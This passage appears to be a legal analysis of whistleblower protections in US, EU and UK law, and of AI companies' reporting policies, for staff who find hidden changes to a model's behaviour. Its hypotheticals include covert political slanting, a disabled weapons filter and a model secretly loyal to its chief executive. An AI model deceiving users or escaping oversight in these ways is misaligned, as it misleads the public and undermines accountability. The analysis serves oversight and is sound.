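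A stock listing would give employees more protection. Sarbanes-Oxley would protect reports to a manager, and the employer could not use an agreement signed in advance to force a retaliation claim under that act into private arbitration. The company would also publish more statements that a hidden change could contradict. For example, it might tell investors in its annual report that political neutrality is essential to keeping government customers. An employee who knew that managers had deliberately slanted the product would then have a much stronger reason to suspect securities fraud.

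Sarbanes-Oxley can protect staff at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta because these companies are already public. At a recently listed company, coverage depends on when its registration took effect, and an announcement that it plans to sell shares isn't enough. Employees generally have only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department.

Securities fraud laws apply to private companies that raise money from investors, and Dodd-Frank's protection extends to employees of those companies. An employee of a private AI developer could write to the SEC if, for example, executives had shown investors test results from a model that customers never received. A small hidden change that did not affect the company's value would be a poor basis for a report.

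### Contracts that silence staff

Employees often know less about these statutes than about the confidentiality agreement they signed. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee said they believed that using government channels would have breached their agreement. This belief can keep an employee quiet even when a court would refuse to enforce the agreement.

OpenAI's exit terms became the best-known example in 2024. Departing employees had to accept broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or risk losing equity they had already earned. The non-disparagement term would have forbidden them from criticising the company for life, even if the criticism was based entirely on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, an organisation that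 supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

After the terms became public, OpenAI apologised and promised to remove them from future contracts. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal.

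In July 2024, OpenAI employees alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company had imposed non-disparagement terms, made staff give up the financial awards Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Their main legal basis was SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

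The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The complaint against OpenAI was still unresolved in June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues. They add that OpenAI said it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but that this fell short of a promise not to punish employees for making them and did not appear to cover Congress.

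Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's agreements, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing both SB 53 and Grassley's later bill, though it acknowledges that the direct link is unknown.

California's protection against contracts that prevent whistleblowing now depends partly on the employee's job. Section 1102.5 bans any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports. SB 53 adds the word "contract", but only for covered employees. A court might well refuse to enforce a contract that stopped an infrastructure engineer who isn't covered from reporting a crime, but the engineer would have to rely on Section 1102.5 and on judges' views of public policy.

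Whistleblowers may also reveal trade secrets, such as the design of a steering vector or the list of words that triggers a classifier, which may have commercial value because competitors don't know them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed with a court under seal. It does not cover giving the secret to a journalist, and it does not excuse someone who broke the law to obtain the material.

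This immunity protects employees from liability under trade-secret law but does not prevent their employer from firing them. Section 1102.5 would normally protect their jobs, but it has an exception for employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. An engineer who sends the FTC an adapter's full design might therefore defeat a trade-secret lawsuit but still face a dispute over whether the company could lawfully fire them. Reporting only what the adapter does to users reduces this risk. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no similar exception, which gives covered employees another advantage.

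### New York, Congress and federal preemption

New York protects more kinds of report than California's general law does. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It also protects former employees and independent contractors. LawAI describes a similar standard for all employees in Illinois. Reports of hidden changes to a model's medical or crisis advice would fit these laws far more easily than SB 53, because the employee would not have to predict 50 casualties from one incident.

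New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) finds its transparency provisions substantially identical to SB 53's and notes that the state's financial regulator will have some power to write detailed rules. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but it creates new duties for developers, and section 740 protects employees in New York who report that a company has broken them.

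The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) is the federal proposal that would help most. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines an "AI violation" to include any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. That would include deception under the FTC Act, so the bill would protect employees nationwide who report a misleading hidden change.

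The bill also covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It protects current and former employees and contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress, but not those who go to the press. If the Labor Department doesn't decide a complaint within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and request a jury trial. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract can waive these rights.

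The bill might not protect employees who report hidden changes in everyday software, because its definition of an artificial system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor". An employer might argue that this exclusion covers an assistant built into an office program. The employee could reasonably respond that the bill's broader definition of artificial intelligence also includes techniques such as machine learning.

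S.1792 has not advanced since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the bill's best chance of reaching a vote, and they were still urging Congress to act in August. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, so an employee would need to check the final version before relying on the amendment. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act creates no rights unless it becomes law, through the defence bill or separately.

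Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a competing proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would do less for whistleblowers because its whistleblower section covers only reports of federal violations. Bullock calls the lack of effective protection "a serious defect" and argues that the section adds little for employees in California, who can already report federal violations under state law. The section could still help employees in states with weaker protections.

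The draft would also override, or preempt, some state laws for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that this clause focuses on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Generally applicable laws would be exempt, so section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute, should remain in force. SB 53's transparency rules might not, and without them California employees would have fewer violations to report.

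The draft defines development as what a company does before deployment, and exempts "post-deployment activities". A state law about adding a hidden adapter to a released chatbot could therefore have a better chance of surviving preemption than one about how the developer trained the chatbot. Bullock finds the exemption unclear and expects courts to interpret the preemption clause more broadly than some of the bill's defenders do.

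President Trump also tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order signed in December 2025. Such an order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it can't repeal them. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need a bipartisan deal in Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September, Senate negotiators had another draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so California employees could lose its protections if Congress passes such a law.

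### A covert political tilt under each law

Suppose a private company in San Francisco sells chatbot subscriptions and states on its website that it never adjusts answers to favour a political party. Before an election, it loads an adapter that makes answers about one party's candidates less favourable, but only for users in three states. An infrastructure engineer finds the change and reports it to a manager and to the FTC, describing the change's effect but not its design. The engineer doesn't work on catastrophic risk.

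A political slant in a chatbot's answers is probably legal by itself. A newspaper can endorse a candidate, and the company would argue that the First Amendment gives it the same freedom with its chatbot. But the company may be breaking the law if it tells paying customers that the answers are neutral when it has deliberately slanted them.

| Law or proposal | Would it protect the engineer? | Reason |
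|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | No | It may make the false promise illegal, but has no protection for employees |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Probably | The engineer can reasonably suspect deceptive advertising and has told eligible recipients |
| SB 53, report of a danger | No | The engineer isn't a covered employee, and the tilt creates no catastrophic risk as defined |
| SB 53, report of a violation | Almost certainly not | The false promise concerns politics, not catastrophic risk or the safety framework |
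| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No, while the company is private | After a listing, a reasonable suspicion of wire or securities fraud could qualify |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No, on these facts | The engineer has not written to the SEC and would need to suspect a securities violation |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only for contact with the SEC | The company can't obstruct a report about a possible securities violation |
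| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Not from dismissal | It gives immunity from trade-secret liability for a qualifying confidential report to the FTC |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | No, for this engineer in California | An engineer in New York could probably report the suspected deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | It concerns catastrophic risk and has no whistleblower protections of its own |
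| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) | Yes, if enacted and the suspicion is reasonable | Deception under the FTC Act would be a federal violation connected with AI |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Probably, if enacted | It covers reports of federal violations |

The engineer's protection depends heavily on what the company promised on its website. If the company had promised only to "strive for balance", the engineer's case under section 1102.5 would be weaker. If it had promised nothing, the engineer might have no protection at all, even though the same tilt could influence the same voters. Evidence that the company had coordinated the adapter with a candidate's campaign would also change the engineer's legal position, because a corporation's help to a federal campaign can be an illegal contribution.

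Legal protection depends just as much on who receives the disclosure. If the engineer had gone only to a newspaper, none of the laws or bills in the table would have protected the disclosure, even if it was accurate.

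## Legal protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Unlike the American laws above, European law protects some employees who take their concerns to the press. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), often called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, so an engineer in Dublin would bring a retaliation claim under Irish law. In a 2025 guide, Koivula and Koch reported that every member state had passed such a law, but that the European Commission had found weaknesses in several, including in their protection against retaliation.

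### How the Directive works

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants and former workers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. A former contractor who built a hidden adapter would qualify, whereas SB 53 protects only certain safety staff.

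The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data. Conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts as a breach. When making the report, the employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope. An honest mistake doesn't remove the protection, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report something false.

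Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Employees can also report directly to a public authority, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

An employee who goes public keeps the protection in two situations. In one, they have already reported to an authority, not just internally, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline. In the other, they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively, for example because somebody may destroy the evidence. A company can withdraw a hidden adapter in minutes, so the engineer might rely on that last ground.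 But the company may be unable to erase the records of the adapter, and a court may ask why the engineer didn't give an authority the chance to secure them.

If the company then dismisses the engineer, retaliation is easier to prove under the Directive than under California law. The engineer has to establish only that they made the report and suffered harm at work. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves duly justified grounds for its action.

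Neither a confidentiality agreement nor an agreement to take disputes to private arbitration can override these rights. An employee may reveal trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to expose the breach. The Directive doesn't excuse someone who committed a crime to get the information, and it doesn't affect national rules on classified material.

### The AI Act since August 2026

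Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change Article 87 or its starting date.

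In December 2026, the Directive covers an employee who reports a suspected breach of any AI Act rule that already applies. A report about a secret change to a recruitment tool is less clearly covered, because recruitment is one of the high-risk uses whose main rules don't apply yet. Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow in updating their own whistleblower laws, so a lawyer should check national law before the employee relies on Article 87.

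The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since the Omnibus, it has also been the only authority supervising most products a company builds on its own model, which would normally include ChatGPT and Claude. A national regulator that suspects a breach in such a product can ask the AI Office to act, but the office has up to four months to reply.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

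The AI Office opened an online channel for insiders in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a company under the office's supervision can report harmful practices or other violations of the Act. They can write in any EU language and attach documents. The tool gives each person a secure inbox where the office's staff can ask them questions without learning their identity.

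AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on identifying information. AIWI had given limited advice on the channel's policies, so it isn't an entirely independent judge of them. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to tell the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

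Details in an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it, even if it was sent over an encrypted connection. If only four people knew about an adapter that changed a model's behaviour, a report describing it in detail lets the company narrow its search to those four. The EU Whistleblower Directive still protects an anonymous reporter whom the company later identifies, provided that the report met the Directive's conditions.

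This form is easy to confuse with a separate one for the general public. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, the public form requires a name and contact details and doesn't accept complaints about the main duties of general-purpose model developers.

The Commission's page on the whistleblower tool gives no figures for reports received or investigations opened, so the tool's practical value is still unproven. But for the products it supervises, the office can order a company to explain a system, give access to it and preserve records. The power to preserve records matters most when the company has already reversed the change being reported.

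### From a broken spec to a breach of EU law

Departing from a model spec doesn't by itself break the AI Act. Specs reach the AI Office through Measure 7.1 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but the Code is only one way to comply with the Act. It is voluntary, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The binding duties are in the Act, where Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents.

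An employee would therefore have to connect the hidden change to a systemic risk and explain how it undermined the safeguards the company had described to the AI Office. The Code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation, which includes deceiving large populations or important decision-makers. Chan points out that a spec's rules against deception and manipulation relate to harmful manipulation, so a signatory could have to document how well its model follows them. A signatory probably has no such duty for a rule that the model should obey the law, because that rule relates to none of the four risks.

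The company might object that these duties concern the model, while the change was in a filter or router. This defence would be weak if the company had changed a safety filter, because the Code treats filtering inputs and outputs as a way to reduce a model's risks. It would be stronger if the change was to an adapter that only affects tone.

The engineer could also report a suspected breach of the Act's Article 5, which applies to systems as well as models. It bans AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A secret slant in election answers might meet this test. Proving the harm would be difficult, but the engineer only needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

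### Consumer law as a second route

Many hidden changes are too small to fall under the AI Act but could still mislead customers. Among the consumer laws on the Whistleblower Directive's list, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is especially relevant. It bans misleading claims that are likely to affect a consumer's choices. It also covers a company that says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it, as long as the commitment is firm and verifiable. It is debatable whether a company's own model spec counts as such a code, but a precise promise on a sales page could be a misleading claim even if the spec does not.

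The Digital Content Directive applies more directly to undisclosed changes. If a company changes a digital service during a contract beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, the contract must give a valid reason for the change and the company must clearly inform the consumer. The provider of a paid chatbot could break this rule if the chatbot started softening its answers about a water company without notice, even if no specification of its behaviour existed.

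Both laws protect consumers but not businesses, so they would have done little for the research organisations that the original Fable 5 safeguard affected. Reports under these laws go mainly to national consumer authorities, which may know much less about AI than the AI Office does. The judgements below assume that the change reaches users in the EU.

| Hidden change | AI Act | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|
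| The company switches off its filter against weapons requests | Probably a breach, because it removes a safeguard against a systemic risk | Possible, if the company advertises the filter |
| Answers quietly favour one party before an election | Possible, as harmful manipulation or banned deception | Probable, if the company sells the chatbot as neutral |
| The model is secretly loyal to the chief executive | Possible, if it deceives important decision-makers or escapes proper control | Possible, if it gives consumers bad advice |
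| Answers soften criticism of one water company | Unlikely, unless people could come to serious harm | Probable, if the company promises candid answers or gives no notice |
| Fable 5's original safeguard | Unlikely | Weak, since it mostly affected organisations and the system card disclosed it |
| A week-long test of a warmer tone | Almost certainly not | Unlikely |

### The United Kingdom

The UK did not have to adopt the Directive because EU law stopped applying there at the end of 2020, almost a year before the deadline. Workers in Great Britain rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996. The protection covers employees, agency staff and many contractors, but generally not job applicants or people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

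A report is a "qualifying disclosure" if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a failure to comply with a legal obligation, a danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and deliberate concealment of any of these. A danger to one person is enough, even if it breaks no law. If the water company's accident contaminated drinking water and the chatbot played this down, the engineer could report a danger to health.

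UK whistleblowing law protects workers who report certain listed kinds of wrongdoing. The list does not include a model's departure from its developer's specification, but it does include breach of a legal obligation. Such an obligation can come from a contract as well as a statute, so an engineer who reports a departure from the specification could point to a promise in the company's terms of service or to British consumer law.

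The conditions are stricter for disclosures outside the company, and strictest for disclosures to the press. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief described above. To report to a "prescribed person", a body on an official government list, the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that body's remit. A worker who goes to a newspaper can't act for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and the worker must normally have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. An exceptionally serious failure can justify going to a newspaper first.

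In 2025 the UK's list of prescribed persons for whistleblowing had no entry for AI, and it didn't include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Competition and Markets Authority is on the list for harm to consumers, and the Information Commissioner for personal data. An engineer who found that a company had secretly disabled its weapons filter might have no obvious regulator to tell, and would have to meet the stricter conditions for unlisted bodies to tell the AI Security Institute. Ministers can add a body by order, without a new Act, so anyone planning a report should check the current list.

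Several private members' bills in the UK have proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but none had become law by the end of 2025. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the kinds of wrongdoing that workers can report, but it has no provisions specific to AI.

A dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason for it was a protected disclosure, and compensation has no upper limit. An employee with short service has to prove that this was the main reason, which is a heavier burden than under the Directive. A dismissed worker can ask a tribunal for interim relief, which may keep their pay coming until the full hearing, but must apply within seven days.

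### A change made in California, found in Dublin or London

Suppose the San Francisco company whose model has the covert political tilt also has offices in Dublin and London. An engineer in one of those offices is tracing a fault and finds the adapter, which a colleague in California loaded.

For the engineer in Dublin, legal protection depends partly on which users the adapter affects. If they include people in the EU, the AI Act applies even though the company is based in the US, because it covers providers "irrespective of whether" they are based in the Union (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The engineer can report to the company, the AI Office or Ireland's consumer regulator. Koivula and Koch found in 2025 that Ireland had no prescribed person for AI, but the country's Protected Disclosures Commissioner also accepts external reports. At the time, they thought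 national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection, but the EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national ones.

If the adapter affects only voters in three American states, it probably breaks no EU law, so the Directive doesn't protect the engineer. Irish law still might, because the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 also covers breaches of other legal obligations, wherever the wrongdoing happened and whichever country's law applies. The engineer could therefore report a suspected breach of California's advertising rules to a manager in Dublin and be protected in Ireland.

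British law has a similar clause on wrongdoing abroad, so the London engineer can safely raise the same suspicion with the local employer, or with the American parent if it is responsible. Reporting to outsiders is riskier. Neither the US Federal Trade Commission nor the EU's AI Office is a prescribed person in Britain, so a report to either must meet much the same conditions as a report to a newspaper. If the adapter also misleads British consumers, the Competition and Markets Authority is a safer choice.

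The London engineer can use the AI Office's tool, which AIWI notes is open to people outside the EU, but would not normally have EU protection against retaliation. An EU employment contract could change that. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive covers people who work outside the EU under an EU contract and people based in the EU under a foreign contract, regardless of citizenship.

Engineers in Dublin and London still face some risks under US law. The US immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't clearly cover reports to a European regulator, so the company could try to sue in the United States over the disclosure of the adapter's design, even where EU law treats it as lawful. Stock awards often come from the American parent under a separate agreement, so an engineer who wins a case against the Dublin or London subsidiary might still have to sue for the shares in an American court.

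## Choosing between company channels, regulators and the public

An employee may be allowed to give a report to one recipient but breach their contract by giving the same report to another. The employer's own policy is a sensible place to start, because it usually names the internal recipients and some of the outside ones. By January 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading AI developers had published detailed policies for staff who raise concerns. Neither company listed model spec violations as a separate category, so an employee who finds a hidden change has to work out which category covers it.

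### Anthropic's policy on safety commitments

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Separate policies, which were not public at the time, cover other misconduct, including violations of law. Employees and directors can use the noncompliance policy, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators can too.

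Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), now in version 3.4, deals mainly with safety plans, risk reports and outside review of those reports. The company's policy for reporting RSP violations does not cover its constitution. The original Fable 5 safeguard conflicted with the constitution's standard of honesty but did not obviously break the RSP, so an employee who objected before launch would probably have needed one of the other reporting policies. The RSP reporting policy would apply if the company made a risk report misleading by hiding a change. Anthropic sends risk reports to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors.

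Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes three channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The forum suits informal questions, such as where users can learn about an adapter. An employee who wants an investigation should make a formal report, because colleagues may treat a forum post as a suggestion and close the discussion without establishing the facts.

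The anonymous channel runs on software from NAVEX, an outside company. In the December version, reports went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if they concerned Kaplan's conduct. Both are senior executives, which is a weakness if the leadership ordered the hidden change. The October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

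Anthropic's unpublished policies may cover a hidden change better. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy covered "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices". A secret adapter that contradicts the constitution is a clear example. Anthropic also said that it broadly protects staff who go outside the company when internal channels fail, and that its agreements contain no clauses that could deter them from disclosing safety concerns. Because the policies are unpublished, only employees can check these answers against them, and they should do so before filing a report.

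### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised in January 2026, applies to employees, interns and contractors. It separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" and treats the two very differently (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct includes breaking the law or a company policy. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

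A hidden change could be misconduct or a safety concern. It would be misconduct if someone at OpenAI loaded the water company adapter in deliberate breach of a company policy on AI. The adapter could also match one of the reporting policy's examples of a safety concern, a model producing "unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm". Another example is failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework. The reporting policy doesn't mention the Model Spec, and the "Behavior Spec" it does mention sets standards for staff.

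OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator who collects documents and interviews people, and normally updates the person who made the report within 30 days. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may check on that person 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI reviews safety concerns but says these reviews are not formal investigations. The Compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can send the matter to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. They can also conclude that it is a business decision the appropriate people have already made. OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review ends but sets no deadline.

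This procedure makes sense for a disagreement about whether a new model is safe enough to release, but it works badly for a secret adapter because the relevant executives may have known all the facts and still decided to mislead users. An engineer at OpenAI should state that the report alleges possible misconduct as well as a safety concern, and name the law or company policy at issue. Otherwise, Compliance could establish that a vice president approved the adapter and treat that as resolving the report.

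OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, but they can go to Compliance at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who wrote them. Staff can report to an outside authority without telling the company, and OpenAI's examples include the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. Journalists are not on the list, and the policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) added in its announcement that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

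The European appendix suggests that staff may sometimes go public after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority", but the EU Whistleblower Directive normally requires them to report to an authority first. Employees should follow the Directive, because a court would follow it rather than the appendix.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. AIWI found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it began the revision before receiving them. But the policy offers no appeal and no direct route to the board committee, and it doesn't establish that staff could enforce the promise against retaliation beyond their existing legal rights. It also doesn't mention the monthly updates that SB 53 requires for covered employees.

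### What the other developers publish

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked xAI why it kept its whistleblowing policy private. The company answered, "Only applies to xAI employees." That is a weak reason, because people considering a job at xAI would also benefit from reading the policy.

In the institute's November survey, xAI said its policy covered violations of law, but did not select safety concerns, breaches of its safety framework or misleading public claims. An employee who had found one of Grok's altered prompts might therefore have had to argue that the prompt was illegal. xAI also reported no deadlines for handling a report.

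Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said that people who file reports can go to regulators if it misses a deadline.

These are the companies' own answers, and at least one seems to overstate the protection. OpenAI selected the option for full protection of outside disclosures, and the question's examples included accredited journalists, but it added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected the same option, so their staff shouldn't assume that this answer covers disclosures to the press.

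| Company | What it has published | Whether a hidden change fits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its Raising Concerns Policy, in full | Yes, if the change could cause harm or breaks a law or company policy |
| Anthropic | Its policy on RSP breaches; the wider policies were not public in December 2025 | Under the RSP policy, only if the change also breaches the RSP |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; other policies are internal | Yes, by its own account, if public claims and internal practice differ |
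| xAI | No whistleblowing policy as of November 2025 | Only if it may be illegal, judging by its survey answers |
| Meta | At most fragments of its policy, according to AIWI | Unclear |
| Microsoft | General standards of business conduct; its 2025 framework for frontier models opens the existing channels to concerns about AI governance | Probably, as a concern about AI governance |

Meta did not take part in the November survey. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, replied when a journalist asked whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he didn't name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published.

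In that campaign, AIWI rates six developers, not including Microsoft, on how open they are about their whistleblowing systems. AIWI's *AI Companies* defines three levels. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that a policy exists. At Level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to assess it. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. OpenAI reached Level 1 in 2024, and AIWI raised Anthropic's rating after the partial publication of December 2025. No company had reached Level 2, although Anthropic had committed to monitoring and reviewing its system. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, which AIWI cites, 54 per cent published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

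The ratings only measure openness, so a company could publish a bad policy and score well. Publication still helps an employee who wants to read the rules at home without alerting anyone. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey of insiders wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

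### Whether to report inside the company first

Reporting a hidden change inside the company first has two large advantages. Someone there may have an innocent explanation that the employee couldn't see, and a company that agrees it made a mistake can reverse the change the same afternoon, for example by switching off an adapter. A regulator might take a week just to acknowledge the report. The main disadvantage is that an internal report warns everyone involved, and they may respond by punishing the employee or altering the records.

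An often-cited statistic in this debate is that about 75 per cent of people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC had first raised the problem at work. AIWI traces this figure to the SEC's 2021 annual report to Congress. The figure covers recipients who had worked for the company concerned, and it includes those who understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about the problem. Because it counts only award recipients, it leaves out people whose employer fixed the problem and people who gave up.

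The other statistic is that 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had reported internally first. AIWI attributed these cases to the SEC in December 2025. A month later, it gave the figure as "over 90%" of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws and credited research by Kohn and colleagues. Stephen Kohn is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and leads the National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit. AIWI gives no number of cases for either version, and the source of the 95 per cent figure is unclear beyond AIWI's own article. The safest reading is that a large majority of known victims had reported internally first.

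Neither version means that 95 per cent of people who report internally suffer retaliation. Suppose 950 employees report wrongdoing to their company and 50 report directly to a regulator, and employers retaliate against one in ten of each group. Then 95 of the 100 victims reported internally, even though the risk was 10 per cent for both groups.

To compare the two risks, let a be the share of all reporters who start inside and b the share of retaliation victims who did. The risk of starting inside, divided by the risk of going straight outside, is

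[b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)].

With b at 0.95, the ratio is 1 if a is also 0.95, but about 6.3 if a is 0.75. With b at 0.90 and a at 0.75, it is 3. Nobody knows a for AI companies. The SEC's 75 per cent is unsuitable because successful award recipients are a small and unusual group. The formula also leaves out how common retaliation is overall, so a ratio of 6 could mean a rise from 1 to 6 per cent or from 10 to 60 per cent.

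Reporting confidentially to a regulator probably lowers the risk of retaliation, because an employer can't easily punish a report it doesn't know about. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially where the company's lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. This is good advice for someone with evidence of securities fraud, where the SEC has clear powers and American law can penalise an employee for telling only the company. It suits an undisclosed change in model behaviour less well, because the change may turn out to be a bug and there may be no regulator with clear authority over it.

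There is also some evidence that internal reporting works. A 2020 study from George Washington University, cited by AIWI, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only a correlation, since well-run firms may simply attract more reports, but it counts against the idea that internal channels usually backfire on employees who use them.

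AIWI suggests that insiders consider whether senior managers probably know about the problem, how the company has treated people who raised concerns before, and how independent the people who assess reports are. For a hidden change, what senior managers know usually matters most. If the chief executive asked for the adapter, the engineer should speak to a lawyer about going straight to an authority. In most other cases, asking an informal question is still a reasonable first step.

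### The outside routes compared

Outside recipients differ in how well the law protects a report to them, how quickly they can act and what they can achieve. The table assumes that the employee reveals no more than the recipient needs.

| Recipient | Protection | Speed | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
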